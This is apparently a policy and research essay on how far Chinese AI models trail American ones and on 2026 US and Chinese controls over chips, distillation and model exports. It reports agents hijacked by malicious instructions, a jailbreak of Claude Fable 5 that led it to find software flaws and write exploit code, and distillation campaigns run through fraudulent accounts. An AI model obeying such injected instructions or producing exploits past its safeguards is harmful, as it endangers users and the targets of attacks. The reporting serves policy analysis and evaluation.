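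CAISI also found that DeepSeek had lost its price advantage, with one of the American models costing 35% less than V3.1, on average, for similar performance. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that pulled them away from the user's task, a weakness that capability scores do not measure.

Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the evaluation showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." He had a reason to read it that way, because two months earlier his administration had promised to let Nvidia sell China the H20 again, a promise that is easier to defend if China is far behind. But the evaluation's numbers fit Epoch AI's.

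In November, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far, though still behind the leading American ones. It saw the release as a sign that more Chinese companies could now build models that rank among the country's best.

### V4 Pro: two months behind or eight

DeepSeek retook first place in China in April 2026 with V4 Pro. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then two months old. CAISI (2026) concluded that it performed more like GPT-5, then eight months old. DeepSeek and CAISI had mostly chosen different tests.

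CAISI treats benchmark tasks like exam questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which 200 more points roughly triple the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

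| Benchmark | What it tests | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Contest mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repairs | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | Translating programs between languages; private | 44% | 60% | 78% |
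| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles; not public | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4 Pro nearly matched the American models on well-known public tests but fell far behind on the last three. Part of the reason is that the public tests have become too easy. When the best model scores 96% or 100%, any strong competitor will score close to it. But that does not explain why V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 in contest mathematics and lost to it by 14 to 17 points on the last three tests. DeepSeek may have trained more heavily on the kinds of problems in public benchmarks, or its model may be better at mathematics than at long practical tasks.

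The blogger gleech raises the first possibility for Chinese models in general, citing a model from the Chinese company 01 that scored 8 points lower when testers used fresh data. A result from one older model by another company is weak evidence about DeepSeek. American developers also have a strong incentive to do well on well-known tests.

The measured lag also depends on how CAISI weights its benchmarks. It gives equal weight to five subjects, and two of them, abstract reasoning and cybersecurity, contain a single benchmark each. The three tests on which V4 Pro did worst therefore make up half of the total. The lag would be shorter if mathematics and science had more weight. CAISI is also part of the department that enforces the chip controls, but it committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's reported GPQA score to check that it was running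 the model properly.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar gap on 70 tests of narrow cyber skills, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. V4 Pro scored between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, putting it five to eight months behind. GLM-5.2, a later model from Z.ai, performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, which was released 4.3 months earlier. AISI estimated that leading open models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The gap was somewhat longer on simulated attacks that require many steps.

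All of these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Developers train and test stronger models internally before releasing them, and American companies sometimes hold one back or limit who can use it. When they do, the lag between released models understates the American lead in what each side has built. Chinese developers have unreleased models too, so the size of the error depends on how long each side waits to release its models.

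V4 Pro was more expensive than R1 but still cheap for its ability. It cost $1.74 per million input tokens, about three times R1's launch price, and $3.48 per million output tokens, about 1.6 times R1's. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more. DeepSeek had thus recovered some of the price advantage that V3.1 had lost.

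It also became easier to run DeepSeek's models without Nvidia's chips. The open-source project vLLM Ascend lists V4 Pro as working on several configurations of Huawei's chips, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times. This applies to running the model, which is easier for Chinese chips than training it.

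DeepSeek did not hold first place for long. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 passed V4 Pro in AISI's tests. Taboga notes that GLM-5.2 also led the open models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge, until Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. DeepSeek is now one of several strong Chinese developers, and others made the models that most recently worried American investors and officials.

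### Kimi K3

The day after Kimi K3 appeared, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding on Arena, where people compare models' answers. In Arena's text ranking, it placed above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40% less. American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind.

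K3's other results were strong but did not support the headline. It scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, third behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and about level with Opus 4.8, and came second to Fable 5 on a test of long office projects. K3 trailed Fable 5, the best American model, even on the 35 benchmarks that its developer, Moonshot, chose to publish. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) found that K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on only 12.

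K3 was further behind in cybersecurity. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The leading American models achieved it on 20 of the 41 flaws, on average, and K3 on none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the leading American models to step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models finished it in six and seven.

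The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and anyone can download its weights. For an ordinary attacker, the American models' practical advantage over K3 may therefore be smaller than their advantage in the scores, or K3 may even be more useful.

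In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi estimated that the model was at least four months behind the frontier, with a median guess of six, and thought its benchmark scores overstated its ability. He also said the lag was shorter in months than before but that "the months are denser now." Epoch AI's figures for 2026 show the same pattern.

R1 and K3 both came close to the best American models, and both shook share prices. But K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters, more than four times as many as R1, and was priced close to frontier models. It produced 33 tokens per second, less than half the speed of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot soon had more customers than it could serve and temporarily stopped taking new subscriptions. American companies responded with several new releases in quick succession, and K3 soon lost third place.

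### Computing power on each side

Z.ai had run out of serving capacity before Moonshot did. After it released GLM-4.7 in December 2025, demand overwhelmed its servers, and it cut daily new registrations for its coding product to 20% of their previous level. An Asia Society commentary arguing for tighter controls cites this case, along with frequent interruptions to DeepSeek's service, as evidence that Chinese developers are short of chips. Turning away paying customers is better evidence of a shortage than service problems, which are weak evidence on their own because popular American services also fail under load.

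RAND had argued in 2025 that this was the American advantage to watch. It expected models to converge, but the United States owned far more and better chips and could use them to run AI throughout its economy. RAND overestimated China's models, but its point about chips has held up well.

Epoch AI found a tenfold gap in 2025 spending between Anthropic and two Chinese rivals. With its budget in late 2026, Anthropic could have rented over 2 million chips, while Huawei had reportedly allotted DeepSeek 16,000. The chips differ and DeepSeek has other hardware, but the gap is too large for these facts to reverse it.

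Chinese factories can't close that gap quickly. According to the Asia Society commentary, the chipmaker SMIC's most advanced process costs an estimated 40 to 50% more than the equivalent at Taiwan's TSMC, and its yield, the share of chips that work, is reportedly about a third of TSMC's. Based on yield alone, SMIC has to process about three times as many silicon wafers to make the same number of working chips. Chinese companies also lack enough high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory and processor in one unit.

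Chinese accounts stress growth. Tao reports that SMIC's monthly capacity reached about 1.12 million wafers (counted as eight-inch wafers) at the end of September 2026, 10% more than a year earlier. But that total covers every kind of chip SMIC makes, so it does not show how many AI chips China can produce. One of the analysts Tao quotes says the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers, remain a bottleneck.

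Chinese developers also use chips outside China. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips in other countries were crucial to the development of Kimi K3. If that is right, the Chinese model that came closest to the frontier in 2026 depended on American hardware, as V3 had, and Washington could still cut off some of the computing power behind China's best models.

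### Forecasts for 2027

In November 2026 Washington moved to do that with a rule against large-scale remote access, while American developers made it harder to train on their models' answers. Forecasts changed within days. Tao reports that CNBC expected the performance gap to widen through 2027. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) put the gap at up to nine months. In *AI*, Parekh (2026) described the American lead as growing from between three and six months to nine months.

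A nine-month lead would be much longer than the earlier estimate of three months, but CAISI had already measured a lead of eight months in the spring. How much the lead is expected to grow therefore depends mostly on which earlier estimate one accepts.

The forecasts are based on reported delays. Z.ai missed a November target for GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, and might not release it until the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to people familiar with the companies' plans quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot expected the time between its major models to grow from six months to 12 or more if it lost all its computing power abroad. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent had said publicly that its next model would be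 late, and that Alibaba had said publicly that its cloud business would grow more slowly until 2028.

Moonshot's estimate implies that the delay would add three months to its average lag behind the frontier, provided that the next Kimi model is as close to the frontier as K3 was. This assumes that the frontier moves steadily and that each new Kimi model is six months behind it at release. With a release every six months, Moonshot's lag would grow from six months to 12 before the next model arrives, averaging nine. With a release every 12 months, it would grow to 18 and average 12. China as a whole would lose less, because Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and others release models at different times.

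The evidence for a slowdown is still weak. Most of it comes from anonymous insiders, and a developer that is late for ordinary reasons may prefer to blame Washington. The new rule took effect on November 19, so it can hardly be the main reason GLM-5.5 was not ready that month. One of The Business Times' sources blamed the delay partly on American safeguards against distillation.

In the meantime, on November 23, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times as large. The company's word isn't enough to establish that, but critics of the controls would predict this response, because a company that can't get enough chips looks for a more efficient design, as DeepSeek did.

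There are also doubts about how long a wider gap would last. Experts in *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026), an AFP report carried by Deccan Chronicle, described the loss of chips as a short-term problem that gives Beijing more reason to develop its own. Tao's sources also expected the curbs to speed up the move to Chinese chips, particularly for running existing models. But even in a state-owned newspaper, the telecom analyst Xiang Ligang said the gap between the best models "could persist for quite some time." He expected China to compete on cost and wide use.

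In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down for safety reasons. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other routes. Chinese developers would slow down too if most of their progress is derived, because they would have less to learn from, but they would catch up if most of it is homegrown. The current lag in months can't show which is the case.

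### The lead by measure

The American lead in capability more than doubled between R1's release and the end of 2025, based on the estimate that R1 was three months behind. The lead then shrank in the first half of 2026, at least when measured in months. Estimates still put K3 further behind than R1 was, and no later release shows that China has caught up.

Training cost is harder to judge because the companies publish so little. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that GPT-5 took about 16 times as much computation to train as R1 or Kimi K2 Thinking. K2 Thinking scored nearly six points higher than R1 with almost the same amount of computation, so Chinese developers kept finding efficiency gains. By 2026, however, the Chinese models closest to the frontier were several times larger and more expensive to use than R1.

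The American lead in computing power has grown, which affects Chinese developers most when they serve customers. But the American share of use has fallen. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, and by July 2026 the four big American developers' closed models handled only 23% of the tokens on OpenRouter. Many users of other models chose one they knew was some months behind, because it was cheaper or because they could run it themselves.

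## New limits on remote computing, model copying and model exports in 2026

Until the end of 2025, American export controls dealt mainly with chips going to China. Chinese developers could still train on the answers of American models, use those models directly, or rent Nvidia chips in a third country. During 2026 the US government acted against each of these practices, and China drafted its own export controls.

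| Date (2026) | Measure | Direction | What it restricts | Official reason | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 23 | White House memo on distillation | Tighter, but not binding | Training on American models' answers | Large copying campaigns, mainly from China | Complaints from American developers |
| June 12 | Commerce Department letter to Anthropic | Tighter | Foreign access to two Claude models | Possible use by military intelligence in China, Russia and elsewhere | A reported way around one model's safeguards |
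| June 30 | Withdrawal of the letter | Looser | The same two models | A new assessment of the risk | New safeguards and promises from Anthropic |
| October 16 | China's draft export controls | Tighter | 23 AI technologies | Preventing misuse, among other aims | Unclear |
| November | End of Nvidia's H200 shipments to China | Tighter in effect | H200 and related chips | None; a company decision | The departure of Nvidia's chief executive |
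| November 19 | BIS rule on remote access | Tighter | Chips in foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies | Stopping a way around existing controls | Older plans, probably hastened by allegations about Nvidia's chief executive |

### What distillation copies

To distill a model, a developer sends it many prompts, saves the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. Researchers call the original model the teacher and the other one the student. The student picks up whatever shows in the answers, such as how to break a problem into parts or when to run code. The developer does not get the teacher's weights, training data or design, and learns little about subjects the prompts did not cover. The developer also needs a capable model to start from.

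Even so, a distilled model can do nearly as well on short problems as the model it was trained to imitate. DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored within about seven points of R1 on the AIME mathematics contest.

On long tasks, a small difference in accuracy can become a large one. Suppose a model has a probability ε of making a fatal error at each step, the errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. Its chance of failing a task of T steps is then

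$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^{T}$$

| Steps in the task | Teacher's chance of failure (ε = 0.2%) | Student's chance of failure (ε = 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 18.1% | 63.4% |
| 300 | 45.2% | 95.1% |

These two models would look almost equally good on single questions, but the student would fail most tasks of 100 steps. Real models can notice and fix some of their mistakes, so the formula overstates how often they fail. But a student that has seen only its teacher's successful work has had little practice at recovering from mistakes, so one mistake makes the next more likely. Developers usually address this by letting the student attempt tasks itself and rewarding it for success, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. That takes much more of the developer's own computing power than copying answers does.

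DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K3 were furthest behind American models on hacking and other difficult practical tasks. Heavy distillation could produce that pattern, but so could a general shortage of computing power.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

In late January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but did not publish it. Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, made the same accusation (Associated Press report in Michigan Public, 2026). DeepSeek later said it had not deliberately trained V3 on OpenAI's answers.

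Distillation cannot easily explain all of R1's ability. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply collect the full text. The Hong Kong experiment with a small Qwen model also produced reasoning like R1-Zero's without worked solutions. OpenAI's answers could still have improved V3, the model R1 was built on.

The accusations became more specific in February 2026. According to Defense One (2026), OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distill American models using new, better hidden methods. On February 23, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

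| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It said the companies bought access from resellers, who spread requests over large networks of accounts and replaced any account that Anthropic closed. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. Anthropic said it identified the three companies from IP addresses, data attached to the requests and signs of the infrastructure behind them. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular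 researchers at the company. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. If each averaged 2,000 tokens, 150,000 exchanges would total 300 million tokens, or about 0.002% of the text DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. That is far too little to give a model general knowledge. But DeepSeek used only 800,000 examples in the third stage of R1's training and a few thousand in the first, so 150,000 good exchanges could make a difference late in training.

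Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers, which gets around a developer's decision to hide that reasoning. It says DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against written criteria, so that Claude could serve as the judge in reinforcement learning. A judge can score the attempts of the model being trained, including the bad ones, which addresses the weakness of plain copying on long tasks. It also extends reinforcement learning to questions whose answers a computer can't check automatically.

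Anthropic and OpenAI both compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, an article in favor of sanctions, concedes that the public record "does not yet show how central" distillation is to any Chinese company's models. Judging by the number of exchanges, the accused companies seem to have found them useful, but nobody has published a comparison of a Chinese model with and without Claude's answers.

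Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) replies that distillation is a widely accepted technique that American companies have portrayed as theft. Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate and uses it to make smaller versions of its own models. The paper doesn't address Anthropic's actual complaint, which is about false accounts and the breach of its terms. Fortune (2026) also asked where standard industry practice begins.

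Anthropic also argued that people had wrongly taken the fast progress of Chinese developers as proof that export controls do not work, when much of that progress came from American models. It added that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips, so the controls limit copying too. The first point is reasonable to the extent that copying helped. The second is weaker, because the American company's chips generate the answers and the copier needs chips only to train on them. Distillation can even reduce the number of chips a developer needs, since DeepSeek's small models took less computing to train on R1's answers than with reinforcement learning.

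### What Washington did about distillation

On April 15, Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, with Moolenaar as a co-sponsor, according to The Next Web. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later. The bill would give the government 180 days to identify foreign companies that extract capabilities from American models, along with the resellers that help them, and would create a public list of offenders. Officials would then vote on whether to put those companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist. The president could also choose to freeze their assets. Just Security favors leaving that choice to the president, because a threat he can withdraw gives the companies a reason to stop.

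In a White House memo on April 23, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused organizations based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. He promised to share intelligence with American developers, help them improve their defenses and explore ways to punish the copiers. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports his concern that copiers could sell cheap imitations that lack the original's safeguards. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called the memo the first major American response to the companies' complaints. The memo was a policy statement and imposed no sanctions.

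Associated Press reporter O'Brien, who covered the memo, linked it to China narrowing the gap in AI. The day after Kratsios signed the memo, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing. Officials had not mentioned DeepSeek when they explained their decisions on chips in 2025, but it was one of their main examples of distillation.

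In early June, Trump signed a national security memorandum that told military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to protect frontier models from foreign theft, including distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. In July, days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Bessent wrote that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" when Chinese companies' covert distillation amounted to theft, Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported. The timing suggests that a strong Chinese model had made officials more willing to threaten penalties, though Bessent's stated reason was the copying.

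S&P Global (2026) reported on July 17, citing CSIS, that BIS had added no company to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. Kyle Chan of Brookings had suggested one reason in April, when he said Trump might not want to upset Xi Jinping before a planned visit to Beijing. Chan also expected that finding the copiers among ordinary customers would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack."

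American developers could search more effectively if they shared what they knew about suspicious accounts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already exchange some information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. They limit this sharing because antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors. Just Security recommends that the government state that sharing security information is legal. *AI Distillation Attacks*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends that the government treat distillation and access to chips as one problem.

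### Open weights

Action against individual companies cannot easily undo copying once the copier has published its own model's weights. Just Security cites an analysis of a second round of diffusion, in which other Chinese companies learn from the models and methods published by the few that distilled American models. Anyone can then use the resulting models without opening an account in the United States.

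Axios reported that the administration had considered putting Chinese AI companies on the Entity List because of the risks from their open models. But many American companies depend on such models, and blacklisting a developer would raise difficult questions for firms that have built products on its weights. In July 2026, American companies published an open letter defending open weights. Supporters of open models said competition was needed, while the large developers of closed models warned about misuse. Axios concluded that the White House wanted to preserve open development while punishing Chinese companies for distillation.

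That position is hard to maintain in practice, because if a Chinese company distills Claude and publishes the resulting model, sanctions on the company leave the model in circulation. A ban on using Chinese models affects only the organizations it covers, which under the No Adversarial AI Act would be federal agencies. None of the measures in the table stops an American developer from publishing weights or an American company from downloading Chinese ones.

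### Export licences for Claude

Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9, 2026. Claude Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, went to a small group of organizations for defensive work. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests.

On the afternoon of June 12, Commerce Secretary Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not immediately check users' nationalities, so it shut off both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

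Lutnick wrote in a letter seen by Reuters that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models (Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). The immediate trigger was a finding by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 in a way that got past its safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

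Anthropic replied that less capable models could do the same. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit. This is the argument from foreign availability, applied to a model instead of a chip. Withholding an American model protects very little if a Chinese model already has the same ability.

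However, the argument covers only what Amazon's researchers found. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so a more general way around Fable's safeguards could give users access to hacking skills that no Chinese model had. Anthropic said that nobody had found such a method for Fable 5, but that making a model completely resistant to them is probably impossible.

More than 80 cybersecurity specialists asked the government to lift the restrictions. The government allowed some American organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and withdrew the whole licence requirement on June 30. In a statement, Lutnick referred to an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, though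 it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company promised to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Fable 5 returned on July 1 without a licence requirement, but Lutnick reserved the right to impose one again.

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. That makes retaliation a possible motive. But the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners at first, which suggests a wider worry about powerful models.

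### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter was the first use of a power in the Export Control Reform Act to put temporary controls on emerging technology, an expert told Reuters. As with the H20 in 2025, the government imposed the requirement by writing to one company. An "is informed" letter like this one does not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the letter had not gone through such a review.

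The legal difficulty is that users of Fable 5 never receive its weights, which stay on a server while users send questions and get answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the owner "releases" the technology. BIS said in 2016 that potential access is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In addition, the regulation Lutnick cited deals with military intelligence users from particular countries, while his order covered every foreign national.

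The government's best answer is that if users can rebuild part of a model from its replies, a process called distillation, selling them those replies comes close to handing over the technology. According to the Harvard essay, this argument is unlikely to succeed. A skilled programmer can work backward from a finished program to its human-readable source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the program as a release of the source code.

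An American company sued over the order on June 23. The government withdrew the order a week later, so the legal question may remain open until BIS tries again. On June 2, Trump had set up a voluntary process under which developers can show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow that process.

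The AI Diffusion Framework would not have solved the problem even if BIS had enforced it, because it restricted the export of model weights but not the use of a model over the internet.

### The remote-access rule

Renting a chip abroad raises a similar legal problem, because the chip does not move when a Chinese company starts using it. In January, the House passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to such rentals. The January H200 rule also required Chinese buyers to screen remote users, according to the Federal Register (2026). The rule BIS filed on November 16 regulates the purpose for which a chip is shipped or transferred. According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or the other Country Group D:5 countries.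 The requirement also covers foreign subsidiaries of those companies.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s. The H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3 would have totaled 2.7 times that limit. Chinese companies could therefore run small experiments and modest services abroad under the threshold, but not train a large model.

BIS tried to prevent companies from splitting their orders. If a Chinese company rents 500 H100s in Malaysia and 500 in Thailand, each group is below the limit. But if the operator links the data centers so that they work as one, BIS counts all 1,000 chips, which exceeds the limit. A data center that bought its chips for another purpose also needs a licence before it provides that much computing power to Chinese customers. The rule also covers foreign-made equipment that contains American chips.

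Existing data centers are harder to control, since they may not need any new shipments. BIS gave operators already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one could "face future export restrictions." Losing future supplies is a serious threat to a cloud company that needs each new generation of Nvidia chips. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies open to challenge.

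The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS said these five countries posed an "unacceptable risk of diversion," according to ChinaTechNews' *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026). Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, though exporters must report sales to them. American cloud companies can therefore keep building in Southeast Asia more easily than their local competitors, as they could have under the AI Diffusion Framework.

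### Why the rule came in November

BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the rule would stop Chinese companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing controls. It did not mention DeepSeek or any other Chinese developer. It also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation.

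Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows why remote computing concerned American officials. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the Commerce Department was investigating whether the company had helped Chinese customers get around export controls. Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips, many of them for data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia. The company said it complied with the law, and Nvidia said it had found no evidence that chips were diverted.

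The idea for the rule predated the scandal. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported before the announcement that the department was completing the rule and that it could help officials answer their critics. The scandal therefore probably explains the rule's timing better than its content. Chinese progress may have added to the pressure, since Moonshot had reportedly used Nvidia chips abroad to develop Kimi K3. Officials did not give that as a reason.

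### What Chinese companies stand to lose

The Institute for Progress estimated in October that chips in overseas data centers could supply about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). If the rule removed that third, China's other sources would have to grow by about half to replace it.

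Losing a third of computing power would have a modest effect if every developer shared the loss equally. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, cutting the computing power for a training run by a third lowers a model's score by 0.168 × ln 1.5, or about 0.07. The frontier has been advancing by that much every six weeks. But some companies depend on foreign data centers far more than others, and the effect on them could be much worse. Moonshot, one of these companies, estimated that the time between its major models could double. The estimate of a third is also of what China could have had in 2027, so part of the loss is growth that will not happen.

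Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the training of his company's next models. He thought it would affect companies regardless of when they began leasing or building abroad. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect some of its plans for overseas data centers and said it was still assessing the consequences. Its revenue from AI cloud and computing services had just grown 53% in a year, to nearly 61 billion yuan (about $9 billion), but much of its AI-related cloud revenue comes from China.

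China's Ministry of Commerce objected on November 17 that the American measures interfered with normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies, Tao reports. The complaint is understandable from the viewpoint of a Malaysian data center operator, who may lose a Chinese customer because of chips the operator has already paid for.

### The end of H200 shipments

After Huang's departure, Nvidia said it was "no longer shipping" the H200 and related chips to China. The government had agreed in January to consider such sales case by case, and ABC News attributes the halt to a tougher attitude within the company. The halt is therefore not evidence that officials had changed their minds about Huawei's chips or the spread of AI, but it put Chinese buyers back where they were before Trump offered them the H200.

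Chen Jing, an analyst Tao quotes, thinks the loss affects inference more than training because the chip's main strength is running large language models. He says chips from Huawei and Cambricon can already do much of that work. Another analyst, Ma Jihua, expects a long halt to speed up the switch to Chinese chips. If they are right, the damage to China will be limited, and Nvidia may have trouble winning back Chinese customers.

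American policy was still tightening at the end of November. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, said on November 29 that the government would strengthen export controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. He also expected stricter procedures for sales of next-generation chips. Huang was due to testify before House and Senate committees that week. Representative Michael McCaul, a Republican, expected both parties to support new legislation on chip exports in the next Congress.

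### China's draft export controls

By then China had begun to restrict exports of its own AI. On October 16 its government proposed controls on 23 technologies, some related to models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The Ministry of Commerce said that one aim was to prevent misuse and that companies could still export most AI technology freely.

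China's draft sets different limits from Lutnick's. A Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model in a data center abroad, but foreigners could still use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. This protects the technology while letting Chinese companies sell access to it, which suits a country whose models are cheap and popular abroad. The draft also avoids the legal problem that Commerce created for itself in June.

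China's draft controls also show that a country behind at the frontier can still have technology it wants to keep. The draft exempts anything that developers have already made public in papers or open-source releases, so it would not cover V3, R1 or the efficient training methods DeepSeek has published. New open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.
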